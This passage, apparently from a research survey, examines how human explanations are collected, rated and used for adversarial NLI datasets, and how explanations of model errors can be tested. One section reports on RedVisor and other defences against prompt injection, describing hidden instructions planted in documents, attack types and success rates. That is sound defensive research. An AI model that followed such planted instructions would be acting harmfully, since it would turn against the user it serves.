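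The attacks seem to have helped because they were more varied. Hypotheses from the group with the changing model used a wider range of words and resembled one another less. Their grammar also grew more complex each round, which did not happen in the other two groups. The attacks' wording gave away the label less often: a model given only the hypothesis could guess the label for 75.4% of ordinary examples and 69.7% of attacks on the changing model. None of this variety came from written explanations. Writers saw the model's prediction after each hypothesis and wrote ten for the same premise, which gave them time to learn what it could classify correctly.

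The improvement did not extend beyond the ten premises. On MultiNLI and on HANS, which tests whether models rely too much on shared words, all three final models scored about the same as the starting model. This is perhaps to be expected after training on ten paragraphs, but it means the result supports long-running adversarial collection only for material like the training set. Kaushik and colleagues had found a similar limit when they tested on datasets from other sources.

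### Overconfidence on disputed examples

Verification improves the labels but removes examples that people disagree about. A model trained on the remaining examples may learn that every example has one clear answer. Li and Michael (2022) tested for this effect in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* by training RoBERTa on ordinary NLI data, on Adversarial NLI, and on both combined. They evaluated the three models on about 3,100 ordinary NLI examples, each labeled by 100 people.

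With so many labels, they could measure how closely a model's probabilities matched the spread of human opinion. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

where p(y) is the share of people who chose label y and q(y) is the probability that the model gave it. The result is 0 if the two match exactly. Suppose 60 people out of 100 choose entailment and 40 choose neutral. A model that gives entailment a probability of 70% and neutral 30% has a divergence of about 0.02. One that gives them 98% and 2% has a divergence of about 0.90. Both models pick entailment, so a test of accuracy would not reveal the difference.

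The three models were about equally accurate, including on pairs that people disagreed about. But the one trained only on Adversarial NLI was much more confident, and its probabilities were further from the human ones, especially on disputed pairs. The problem largely disappeared when Li and Michael added ordinary data, as most researchers do when they use adversarial data.

Li and Michael offer only tentative explanations. Verification may have removed too many ambiguous pairs, or writers may have preferred pairs with an obvious answer because these were the surest way to earn the bonus. The adversarial examples also came from different kinds of text than the test pairs, and that difference alone might have distorted the model's confidence. The ordinary training set was nearly six times as large as the adversarial one, so the experiment does not show how much ordinary data a developer would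 need to add.

An explanation could in principle preserve some of the doubt that verification removes, as the comment about "some" and "all" did in the example of Greg's survey. But a training program would have to extract it from the text. Storing the verifiers' separate votes would give the program the same kind of information in a form it could use directly, and nobody would have to write anything extra.

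### Three ways to train on an explanation

Labels fit into ordinary training without any special arrangement, whereas developers have to decide what to do with an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, sort the options into three groups. In ordinary training, a program looks for parameters θ that make

p(Y | X, θ) p(θ)

as large as possible. X stands for the inputs and Y for the labels. The first part measures how well a model with those parameters predicts the labels, and the second, called the prior, expresses which parameters seemed plausible before training. An explanation can become part of Y, an addition to X, or a way of changing p(θ).

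In the earlier pharmacy example, a developer could make the sentence about the three-tablet limit part of Y by training the model to produce it along with the label "contradiction". If the developer added the sentence to X instead, the model would read it together with the pair before choosing a label. The third option better suits the tester's guess about the words "six hours", which the developer could turn into a rule that penalises the model when those words strongly influence its answer. But somebody has to translate the guess into a rule, and a wrong guess would discourage the model from using a feature it may need.

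By 2021, training models to write explanations as well as labels had produced disappointing results. Hase and Bansal cite four studies that did this with human-written explanations, and none improved accuracy on the task itself. The models learned to write coherent explanations, but this seemed to have no effect on how they chose their answers, which Hase and Bansal find surprising and possibly a cause for concern.

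Using explanations as inputs has a different problem, leakage, in which an explanation helps prediction only because it reveals the answer. A person who explains an NLI label usually reveals the label. If a model reads that four tablets "is too many however far apart they are", it can answer "contradiction" without comparing the hypothesis with the leaflet. A test that supplies such explanations would show a large gain, but only because a person had already done the task. Once the model is in use, it won't have a person's explanation for each new input.

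Hase and Bansal therefore tried giving the model explanations of earlier examples. A retrieval program searches the explanations in the training set for ones that might help with a new input, and the classifier reads them along with that input. If z is an explanation the program might retrieve, the probability of a label y for an input x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z | x),

where the sum runs over the possible explanations. The last factor says how relevant each explanation is, and the one before it says what the classifier would answer after reading it.

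Retrieval can help only if an explanation applies to more than one example. Suppose the model has to judge a leaflet for another medicine, which allows two capsules every eight hours and no more than four in a day. The earlier sentence about tablets could help, because it shows that a daily limit applies however the doses are spaced. Most of the reasons in Adversarial NLI, like the one about Bernardo Provenzano, are too specific to help with other examples.

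The retrieval program and the classifier also depend on each other during training. The program learns which explanations are relevant from how much they help the classifier, but the classifier cannot learn to use good explanations until the program finds some. If both start out badly, neither may improve. This is one of the problems Hase and Bansal set out to study.

### The same examples with and without explanations

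Hase and Bansal first built an artificial task whose explanations contained information that the model needed. Models given retrieved explanations were more than 95% accurate, while those without explanations stayed below 65%. This shows that a language model can learn from explanations of other examples under the right conditions. However, because they designed both the task and the explanations, the result does not show how often those conditions occur.

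Hase and Bansal then tried the method on three existing datasets with human-written explanations. One, e-SNLI, adds explanations to the photo-caption corpus of Bowman and colleagues. The other two, TACRED and SemEval, concern the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence. Explanations did not improve the results on any of the three. Hase and Bansal identified six conditions for success in their artificial task, and they suggest that each real dataset failed to meet at least one.

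They also give a more general reason to expect little from explanations. Large language models already encode many facts and can often infer the task from the input, so an explanation helps only if it contains information that the model lacks and cannot easily infer. In their own example, someone asks how many hours it takes to travel between two Ethiopian cities. An explanation that the person wants travel times by car would help, because the question leaves this open. An explanation that a sleeping man is not awake would probably add nothing.

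Explanations might help more on adversarial examples. The three real datasets consisted mainly of ordinary examples, and models already labelled more than 90% of the photo-caption pairs correctly, which left little room for explanations to help. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, the best RoBERTa model got fewer than half of the test examples right, and a person who knows the right answer might be able to supply what the model lacked. The null result on e-SNLI is therefore only moderate evidence about whether explanations of attacks would help.

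There are also grounds for pessimism. A developer would first have to remove the writers' reasons for unconfirmed errors, which are about half of the total. Most of the remaining reasons justify the label with facts from the premise, which a model could in principle have found there. Relatively few contain outside information, such as the year the writer of the *Toolbox Murders* example had in mind.

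None of the teams in these experiments, including Nie and colleagues, trained a model on the human-written reasons from Adversarial NLI. Nie and colleagues present the reasons as material for further study, and all the gains in their paper come from premises, hypotheses and labels. Those gains are good evidence for collecting attacks but are not evidence for or against collecting reasons.

### Reasoning as a defence against planted instructions

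More recent work on security trains models to write an analysis before they act. *RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model will read. The system adds a small trainable component, with about 70 million parameters, to a language model that otherwise stays unchanged. The component inspects the document and writes which sentences contain planted instructions and why. The system then switches the component off, and the original model answers the user with that analysis in its context.

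Liu and colleagues used a program, not human writers, to generate the explanations in their training data. They inserted attacks of five types into ordinary documents, and the program filled in a template for each affected sentence. For a simple attack, the template describes the sentence as an unauthorized command and adds its main verb and object, which another program extracts. Because the researchers had planted the attacks, they could always give the program the location and type of each one. The filled-in templates read like explanations but contain little more information than a detailed label would.

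Before building the system, Liu and colleagues gave three language models the correct analysis of each attack and found that none of the attacks succeeded. They conclude that the models can reject planted instructions but often fail to detect them. That seems plausible, but the experiment does not show that the reasoning mattered. The analysis identified the malicious sentences, so this may be another case of leakage. Simply stating that the fourth sentence was an attack might have worked just as well, but the researchers did not test this.

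The tests of the finished system have the same gap. Liu and colleagues removed some or all of the added component and measured how often attacks succeeded. On one of the models, Llama-3-8B, simple attacks succeeded 58% of the time with no defence, 42% when the unaltered model had to reason before answering, and never against the full system. Training the component therefore made a large difference, but every version they trained learned from the written analyses. To find out what the analyses contributed, they would have needed to train the same component, on the same documents, to report only whether each sentence was an attack.

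Comparisons with other defences provide some indirect evidence. StruQ and SecAlign train the language model itself to ignore planted instructions, without an analysis. PromptLocate searches for the planted text by repeatedly applying a classifier that outputs only yes or no. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B with each defence. The last kind adds text that a program has optimised to make the undefended model follow the planted instructions.

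| Defence | Writes an analysis? | Simple attack | Attack with a faked conversation | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 58% | 73% | 68% |
| StruQ | No | 5% | 14% | 51% |
| SecAlign | No | 4% | 11% | 44% |
| PromptLocate | No | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| RedVisor | Yes | 0% | 4% | 0% |

RedVisor did much better than StruQ and SecAlign, especially against optimised attacks, but PromptLocate stopped the same share of attacks without writing explanations. Searching for attacks separately from answering the user may have mattered more than explaining the result. RedVisor is much faster than PromptLocate, and a person can read its analysis to see why it rejected a sentence. But these results do not show that a model learns to resist attacks better from explanations than from labels.

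### How much an explanation would have to add

Even if explanations help, a team could spend the same time collecting more examples. In Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues report an average of 283 seconds per confirmed error, which gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. Suppose an explanation takes another 60 seconds. This is plausible because the average reason is 21 words long, which takes about half a minute to type at 40 words a minute and leaves the other half for thinking.

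In 100 hours (360,000 seconds), writers could then produce 360,000 / 283, or about 1,272, examples without explanations, or 360,000 / 343, about 1,050, with them. To justify the extra time, an explained example would have to be as useful as 343 / 283, or about 1.21, plain ones. More generally, if finding an example takes t seconds and explaining it takes e, the break-even value is 1 + e/t. As models improve and attacks take longer to find, t rises and the break-even value falls.

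The 283 seconds might already include the time spent writing the reason. Nie and colleagues describe the figure as the time writers spent on attempts until the model made an error or they ran out of tries. This suggests that it excludes that time, but they do not say so. If it does include 60 seconds for the reason, a plain example would take 223 seconds and the break-even value would be about 1.27.

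A larger correction is needed because writers also had to explain the unconfirmed errors. They wrote nearly two reasons for every confirmed error, which at 60 seconds per reason adds about 117 seconds instead of 60.

| Assumption about time | Plain examples in 100 hours | Explained examples in 100 hours | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 283 seconds excludes the reason, and only confirmed errors get one | 1,272 | 1,050 | 1.21 |
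| 283 seconds already includes 60 for the reason | 1,614 | 1,272 | 1.27 |
| 283 seconds excludes the reason, and every apparent error gets one | 1,272 | 900 | 1.41 |

These figures cover only the writers' time. Adding the time verifiers spend on labels would lower the break-even value, because that time is needed with or without explanations. Checking the explanations would raise that value, perhaps by a lot if the checkers need to be experts.

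With a break-even value of 1.21, the gain in accuracy required from explanations can be small, because extra examples usually help less as a dataset grows. Suppose that doubling the number of examples would raise accuracy by two points. Going from 1,050 examples to 1,272 is about 0.28 of a doubling, so the plain examples that a team gives up would have added about half a point, and explanations would have to add at least that much. Explanations did not improve accuracy on the three real datasets that Hase and Bansal tested.

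An experiment on Adversarial NLI could settle the question for that dataset with fairly little work, because the reasons already exist. One model would train on 1,050 confirmed errors with their reasons, and another on 1,272 without reasons. A third would train on the same 1,050 errors as the first, but with the reasons shuffled so that each error had the reason for a different one. If the first model beat the second but not the third, the improvement would have come from something other than the content of the reasons.

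## How an explanation of an answer is judged

A reader can check an explanation of an answer against the input, just as they can check an explanation of why an output is harmful against the output and the rule. The verifiers for Adversarial NLI, however, checked labels but not reasons. Checking takes the least effort if it starts while the writer is still writing.

### Checks while people write

For *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues had 6,325 Mechanical Turk workers explain the labels in the photo-caption corpus of Bowman and colleagues. Each worker saw a premise and hypothesis with their label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, then used them in an explanation. For entailment, the worker had to justify every part of the hypothesis missing from the premise, but one good reason was enough for the other two labels. Camburu and colleagues also wanted explanations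 that made sense without the premise and hypothesis, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women."

The web page rejected an explanation if it had fewer than three words, copied either sentence, left out more than half of the highlighted words, or used only highlighted words. These checks stop the laziest answers but do not test whether an explanation is true. Camburu and colleagues therefore graded 1,000 explanations by hand, with partial credit for incomplete ones. They gave no credit for explanations that just put the two sentences into a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]." A program then searched the whole dataset for similar templates, and workers rewrote the 11% of explanations it found.

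The final error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. The overall figure looks a little low, since the three labels are about equally common in the corpus and their rates average 12%. Entailment was hardest partly because workers often gave only one of several required points, and partly because there is little to explain when a hypothesis nearly repeats its premise. About one explanation in ten was therefore wrong despite all these controls, none of which were applied to the reasons in Adversarial NLI.

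Wiegreffe and Marasović compare e-SNLI with CoS-E, whose creators collected explanations for commonsense questions with fewer checks. In one version of CoS-E, the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 different questions, probably because one worker kept pasting it. But even with e-SNLI's stricter checks and the rewriting, most of its explanations still followed one of 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that some patterns come naturally with the task and need not be a fault. They recommend first watching how people explain a task and then building any natural structure into the form. For NLI attacks, a form might ask for the deciding words in each sentence and how they conflict.

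The e-SNLI workers also explained labels that other people had chosen. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that someone who doubts a label can only guess why it is right. They suggest collecting the label and the explanation from the same person, or at least asking whether the explainer agrees with the label. Doubt about labels is less of a problem in adversarial collection, because writers compose each hypothesis to fit its label.

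They also suggest having a second person edit each explanation instead of only accepting or rejecting it. That would suit adversarial collection, where verifiers have already read the pair and could correct a bad explanation fairly quickly.

### What raters look for

Most rating schemes assess, in some form, whether an explanation is correct, supports the answer, adds information, and is complete. The label for the leaflet pair is contradiction, because the leaflet allows three tablets a day and the hypothesis allows four. Three invented explanations of this pair might be rated as follows.

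| Explanation | Correct? | Supports the label? | Adds information? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis cannot be true if the leaflet is true. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The leaflet requires six hours between tablets. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The limit is three a day and four is more than three, however far apart they are. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first explanation only restates the label, but a rater who asked just the first two questions would give it full marks. The same questions work for harm explanations if the rule replaces the premise. "A customer could take an overdose" may be correct, but it does not support the verdict unless the rule covers unsafe doses.

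In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) used four similar questions to grade explanations by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. One of the researchers graded explanations for 35 pairs, which the model wrote under two kinds of prompt. About three-quarters of the explanations were plausible and 81% supported the label, but only about 60% met both criteria. Fewer than 40% went beyond restating the sentences, and no more than about 10% added new information. The model had the most trouble with contradictions, because it often showed only that a hypothesis might be false.

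Raters can also rank explanations instead of scoring them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 people ranked three explanations for each of 40 factual claims on helpfulness, coverage, redundancy, consistency and overall quality. Raters then do not need to agree on what deserves four points out of five, but a ranking cannot show whether even the best explanation is good enough to keep.

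How much raters agree depends on the question they are asked. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people judged 24 explanations of software failures. They agreed fairly well on whether an explanation gave the cause and helped with a repair, but they were never unanimous on whether it was brief enough.

Even when raters agree, they may be rewarding the wrong thing, because a fluent restatement of the answer can apparently score as well as an explanation that helps. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had Mechanical Turk workers rate explanations for e-SNLI and CoS-E out of five. They also tested whether a language model could predict the answer from the explanation alone. Explanations that allowed this were rated slightly higher on average, 3.21 against 3.02 for e-SNLI and 2.58 against 2.44 for CoS-E. Ratings did not clearly differ by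 whether the explanation improved the model's prediction. Among e-SNLI explanations that gave the answer away, those that improved the prediction averaged 3.18 and those that changed nothing averaged 3.25.

Comparing an explanation's wording with a human one is also a poor way to judge it. Camburu and colleagues used BLEU, a score out of 100 for shared phrases. Different people's explanations of the same pair scored 22.51 against each other, and explanations by one of their models scored almost the same against the human ones, at 22.40. But when the researchers read the model's explanations for 80 pairs it had labelled correctly, they judged only about 35% to be correct.

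### Whether an explanation helps anyone reach the answer

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output. For human-written explanations, Hase and colleagues instead tested whether the explanation helped the observer predict the person's label. The observer was usually T5, a language model they had trained for the purpose.

T5 made three predictions for each example, one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the second prediction is right. Let bᵢ be 1 if T5 is right about example *i* from the input alone and 0 if not, and let aᵢ be the same for the input and explanation together. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is

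LAS = ½ × [ (1/n₀) Σ₀ (aᵢ − bᵢ) + (1/n₁) Σ₁ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ],

where Σ₀ runs over the n₀ examples whose explanations do not leak, and Σ₁ over the n₁ whose explanations do.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those 80 examples, the observer is right 64 times from the input alone and 78 times with the explanation, a gain of 17.5 points. On the other 20, the observer is right 12 times without the explanation and 11 times with it, a loss of 5 points. Without the adjustment, explanations appear to help by 13 points, since total correct predictions rise from 76 to 89. LAS is the average of 17.5 and −5, or 6.25 points.

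About 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer, as estimated with T5. Hase and colleagues fault only explanations that do nothing else, since a good explanation usually makes the answer clear. The human explanations scored above zero, with 14.7 points for CoS-E and 4.3 for e-SNLI, so they did more than give away the answer. The best of the models that Hase and colleagues tested did about as well on each dataset.

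One weakness of LAS is that it counts both groups equally, whatever their size, so half of the e-SNLI score depends on about 3% of the explanations. Another is that T5 may not react as a person would. Three of the researchers took T5's place as the observer for 600 examples and agreed with it about leakage on 468 of them (78%), but their scores for individual examples were only loosely related to T5's, with a rank correlation of 0.29. Explanations that misled T5 often did not mislead a person. LAS is therefore safer for comparing whole collections than for deciding whether to keep one writer's explanation.

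Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, proposed a measure for human-written explanations that also counts how much a model gains if it has trained with explanations. Their Treu score is

Treu = (A_both − A_none) + (A_test − A_none),

where A_none is a model's accuracy without explanations, A_test is the same model's accuracy when explanations appear only at test time, and A_both is the accuracy of a model that had them in training as well. The table gives the three accuracies for T5, and the Treu scores for T5 and another model, BART. CoS-E appears twice because it has two versions. ECQA also concerns commonsense questions, and in ComVE the task is to say which of two sentences defies common sense.

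| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations at test only | Explanations in training and test | Treu, T5 | Treu, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% | 0.591 | 0.483 |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% | 0.197 | 0.263 |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 0.133 | 0.252 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% | −0.157 | −0.140 |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% | −0.284 | −0.164 |

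The formula of Yao and colleagues ranks the five datasets in the same order on both models. They count this consistency as an advantage over plain simulatability, the second half of the formula, which swaps the last two datasets on BART. But the scores of those two datasets differ by only 1.4 points.

The more serious problem is that Treu makes no adjustment for leakage. ECQA explanations average 64 words or word fragments and discuss every answer choice, so a model that has learned to read them may find the right choice there. Treu also ranks version 1.1 of CoS-E above the earlier version, whereas Hase and colleagues had preferred the earlier one because about a fifth of the explanations in version 1.1 came from a small set of irrelevant duplicates. Version 1.1 has five answer choices instead of three, which leaves more room for improvement.

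Models trained with e-SNLI explanations did better than models trained without them, so the negative scores do not mean that the explanations were useless, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The e-SNLI score is negative because a model that had never seen explanations lost 23 points when they appeared at test time. Most of the loss was on neutral pairs, where accuracy fell by more than 40 points, perhaps because people explain neutral labels with negations such as "does not imply". Yao and colleagues advise annotators to avoid counterexamples. That may suit these two models, but a counterexample is often the clearest way to show a person why a label is neutral.

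Two newer studies show other ways to misread a gain in prediction. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), an observer model predicted another model's answers to follow-up questions and could decline to guess. On one set of questions, explanations raised its overall accuracy from 44.5% to 58.6%, mostly because it guessed more often. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 73.3% to 76.8%.

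*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which people read a model's reasoning and answered questions about images without seeing the images. Their answers matched the model's 86.2% of the time but were correct only 69.5% of the time. An explanation can therefore help readers predict a model's answer even when that answer is wrong.

### Explanations that expose a bad label

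These measures all take the label as given, but sometimes an explanation shows that the label is in doubt. Jiang and colleagues built a dataset, LiveNLI, to find out why people label the same pair differently. They had 48 people choose labels for 122 pairs and explain each choice, which produced 1,415 explanations, at least ten per pair. Earlier annotators had disagreed about 110 of the pairs and agreed unanimously about the other 12. Even on those 12, some people in the new group chose other labels and gave legitimate reasons.

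In one premise, most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance. One person chose entailment, reasoning that "most pundits" is a large following. Another chose neutral, because "most" might mean two pundits out of three. A third chose contradiction, because one event could not win anyone a large following overnight. The first two judged the size of the following, while the third judged its cause. Jiang and colleagues found this kind of difference in 28 of the pairs.

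People can also agree on a label for different reasons, as they did in 16 cases. In one example, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter, and the hypothesis is that the speaker is sick of summer. One person chose contradiction because the premise was about winter, not summer, and another because someone who hates winter probably loves summer. A record of labels alone would count this as agreement. The explanations also revealed that six answers, on three pairs, came from people who had misread the sentences. Without the explanations, these would have looked like minority opinions.

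In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) turned this into a procedure for separating mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators with training in linguistics labelled 500 pairs and gave a one-sentence reason for each label they chose. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons made sense for its label. They were not shown who had written each reason, and may not have recognised their own. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it approved their own reason the second time.

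By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the pairs were errors. The annotators approved 89% of their own reasons, and a majority of their colleagues approved 83%. The two tests can conflict. In one pair, the premise says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason for the label, since the premise gives only the lowest price. Two of the other three annotators still accepted the reason. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count the label as an error because the annotator who gave it had rejected the reason.

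In STAR, an arbiter read both sides' reasons and gave another verdict. Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead let a pair keep several labels if each had a reason that survived checking. After the self-check, pairs had an average of 1.5 labels. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after this check, and to 0.69 when they kept only reasons that other annotators had approved. Some increase is expected, because the checks remove labels that people reject. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or nearly 20 minutes per pair for the whole team. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) has since reused data from both rounds to estimate which pairs are hard and which annotators differ consistently from the rest.

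Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether cheaper methods could find the same errors by ranking all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision, in the last column, is higher when more of the real errors are near the top. The small model was trained on the dataset's labels, and labels to which it gave a low probability during training were ranked as suspicious.

| Ranking based on | Uses reasons? | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision |
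|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 15 | 14.7% |
| Small model | No | 24 | 22.8% |
| Labels from 100 crowdworkers | No | 35 | 32.5% |
| Labels from the four annotators | No | 42 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 46 | 31.3% |
| Colleagues' judgements of the reasons | Yes | 47 | 46.5% |
| The four annotators' labels, with the small model breaking ties | No | not given | 50.4% |

GPT-4 found nearly as many errors in its top 100 as the annotators' colleagues did, but it was a stronger model and was also given the reasons, so the test does not show which of these mattered. Combining the four annotators' labels with the small model, which used no reasons, gave the best average precision. A team that only wants to find suspicious labels may therefore do better to collect a few more labels. The reasons were still needed to decide which labels were really errors.

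### Planting the fault first

Raters can judge an explanation more easily if they already know what a good one should mention. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran a model trained to criticise code, and were supposed to check that it missed the bug at least once in three tries. Each resulting adversarial example came with an explanation that is very likely to be right, because the person who wrote it had inserted the bug.

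Raters then compared critiques of the altered code, some written by people and some by models. They scored from 1 to 7 whether each critique had identified the planted bug, and answered separate questions about missed problems, trivial complaints and invented bugs. Raters agreed much more about the planted bug than about the other questions. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug than when they judged ordinary low-rated code without one. The code differed as well, so the description may not explain all of the increase in agreement.

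The separate question about invented bugs matters because a critique can include the planted bug just by listing many possible problems. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques identified more bugs but also included more false or trivial ones. Contractors spent a median of 50 minutes per critique, yet models caught more of the planted bugs. The models also invented more bugs than the contractors did. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, so the author of an explanation should not be the only person to grade it.

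Planted bugs were more severe on average than the mistakes models typically make, and harder for people to find. The critic trained on planted bugs learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. Success at finding these bugs also did not carry over to every task. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and critiques from an early model did not significantly improve their choices.

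A writer who puts a wrong number into a hypothesis is in much the same position as the contractors. A second person could grade the explanation of the answer by checking whether it mentions that number.

### Language models as writers and graders

Language models can write explanations far more cheaply than annotators. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) reports that model-written explanations are good substitutes for human ones for estimating how people's labels would divide on an NLI pair. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to both write and check the reasons in a version of the VariErr procedure, which could save most of the 164 hours that the four annotators spent.

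A person's explanation is evidence of how that person read the pair, but a model's explanation of the same label shows only how someone might have read it. Jiang and colleagues also found that GPT-3's explanations were less varied than the human ones. Both examples they print for the Stephanopoulos pair discuss whether "most" implies a large following, and neither considers whether air strikes were the cause. Newer models may do better, but their explanations still can't show whether the annotator they replaced had misread the pair.

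Researchers have used models to grade summaries and educational feedback, often with moderate to strong agreement with people. *XAI-Arena* (2026) notes that this work had not focused on explanations of AI systems, and proposes a framework for grading them. Results from other recent studies are mixed. The graders in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* came close to people's judgements on whether an explanation gave the cause and helped with a repair, but not on brevity. In the experiment with hidden images, a model that read the same reasoning as the people gave the same answer as them 83.3% of the time, but it agreed with the model that had written the reasoning 94.3% of the time. This fits what Hase and colleagues found in 2020, that models were better than people at predicting models but worse at predicting people. A model grader may therefore overestimate how much an explanation would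 help a human reader.

Graders can also disagree with one another. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compares three of them. Two agreed closely on whether explanations seemed trustworthy (a correlation of 0.86), but the third had almost no correlation with either. All three agreed moderately or strongly on coherence. None of their ratings had a statistically significant correlation with those in a user study. The highest correlation was 0.50, with a p-value of 0.10, which implies only about a dozen data points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

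Explanations are even harder to judge in expert subjects. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used models to judge whether passages from human rights cases were enough to justify the outcome. The models' agreement with a legal expert was fair at best (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and even that was uncertain because there were only 30 documents. A harm explanation that depends on medical or legal knowledge would probably be similarly hard to judge.

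For simpler checks, a model could do the first round of grading. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) describes a grader based on GPT-6 Astra that judged whether explanations of persuasive images were supported by the image. It accepted 247 explanations, and a majority of the human raters agreed on 238 of them (96.4%). It also rejected 33 that most raters had accepted. Having three people spend a minute each on an explanation would cost about $0.60, compared with about $0.017 for the model. A team could pay people to read all the explanations such a grader rejects, but only a sample of those it accepts.

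## How an explanation of the model's error can be tested

An explanation of a model's error is a claim about the model. To test it, someone has to work out how the model would respond to a changed input if the claim were true, then run the model on that input.

### One failure and many possible causes

One premise in the first round of Adversarial NLI is a short biography of Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor. It ends with a list of places where he worked "prior to his assassination". The hypothesis is "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The writer labelled the pair entailment and both verifiers agreed, but the model predicted neutral. The writer explained that someone must have laid waste to a man who was assassinated, and that the system had most likely failed because it did not recognise the phrase "laid waste".

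This is one of the better reasons in the dataset because it names a specific cause, but other causes would explain the failure equally well. The model may have failed to register the killing, which the premise mentions only in passing. It may have registered the killing without inferring that somebody else did it. Or it may have learned the phrase well from sentences about armies and cities, and treated it as not applying to a person. The expert who later tagged this pair listed the idiom, the presupposition, and the link between "assassination" and "laid waste", and a model could fail at any of these.

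The writer had seen only the model's probabilities for the three labels, so had no good way to choose among these causes. Tan distinguishes tasks in which models imitate human judgement from tasks in which they may discover patterns that people miss. NLI is a task of the first kind, so people can usually supply the right label. Predicting which messages will become popular is a task of the second kind, because people cannot find the answer simply by consulting their own judgement. Explaining a model's error is more like predicting popularity, even when the model's task is NLI. Tan also points out that people can produce explanations even for incorrect labels, so a confident explanation is weak evidence that its author knew the cause.

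Tan's car example suggests a better test. Someone who can explain in detail why a car starts can probably also predict what will happen if part of the engine is damaged or removed. An explanation of a model's error should likewise let us predict what the model will do when the supposed cause is gone.

### Two edits and a score

In the Mora García pair, the tester can replace "laid waste to" with "killed". The right label is still entailment, so if the writer's explanation was correct, the model should now predict entailment. The old and new versions form a contrast pair.

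One correction would prove little, because some other edit might have worked too. Writers stop as soon as they fool the model, so a small change of wording would probably reverse many of the recorded errors. The tester therefore also needs to try an unrelated edit of similar size on the original pair. For example, the premise says that Mora García worked for "a number of media outlets", which the tester could change to "several media outlets". Like the edit being tested, this one replaces three words with one. However, the hypothesis is only nine words long, so a change there may affect the model more than a change in the premise. Changing "Another individual" to "Someone else" in the hypothesis would be a useful additional check.

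Suppose the tester finds ten pairs that the model gets wrong and that contain "laid waste". The tester makes each edit separately on all ten, keeping the right label the same, and calculates

score = share correct after replacing the named phrase − share correct after the unrelated edit.

If the model gets 8 of the 10 right after the first edit and 3 after the second, the score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Without the subtraction, the score would count corrections unrelated to the phrase as support for the explanation.

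Ten pairs are too few to be sure of this result. In the most favourable case, the synonym corrects all three pairs that the unrelated edit corrects, plus five more. Even then, a five-to-nil split in either direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

A low score is evidence against the claim that the phrase alone kept the model from the right answer. The phrase may still have been one of two obstacles. If the model also failed to infer that an assassination involves a killer, replacing the phrase would not fix that. A low score is not evidence against the label or the answer explanation.

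The tester should report both shares as well as the score, because a score of zero can mean different things. The score is zero if the model gets one pair in ten right after each edit, and also if it gets eight in ten right after each. In the first case, the phrase was probably not the main obstacle. In the second, the errors disappeared so easily that the test could not single out a cause.

Even a high score is consistent with some explanations that the writer did not intend. "Killed" should help a model that has never encountered the phrase "laid waste", but it should also help one that applies the phrase only to places. To distinguish these two cases, the tester could write a premise in which an army destroys a city and a hypothesis in which the army lays waste to it. A model that labels this pair correctly has probably learned the phrase.

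Some explanations are harder to test in this way. The writer of the pair about the goose on the rugby field suspected that the word "believe" had made the hypothesis look ambiguous. Replacing "believed" with "thought" would leave the same ambiguity, and removing the verb would change the claim to say that the crowd knew the name. The tester would need several new pairs, some with verbs of belief and some without.

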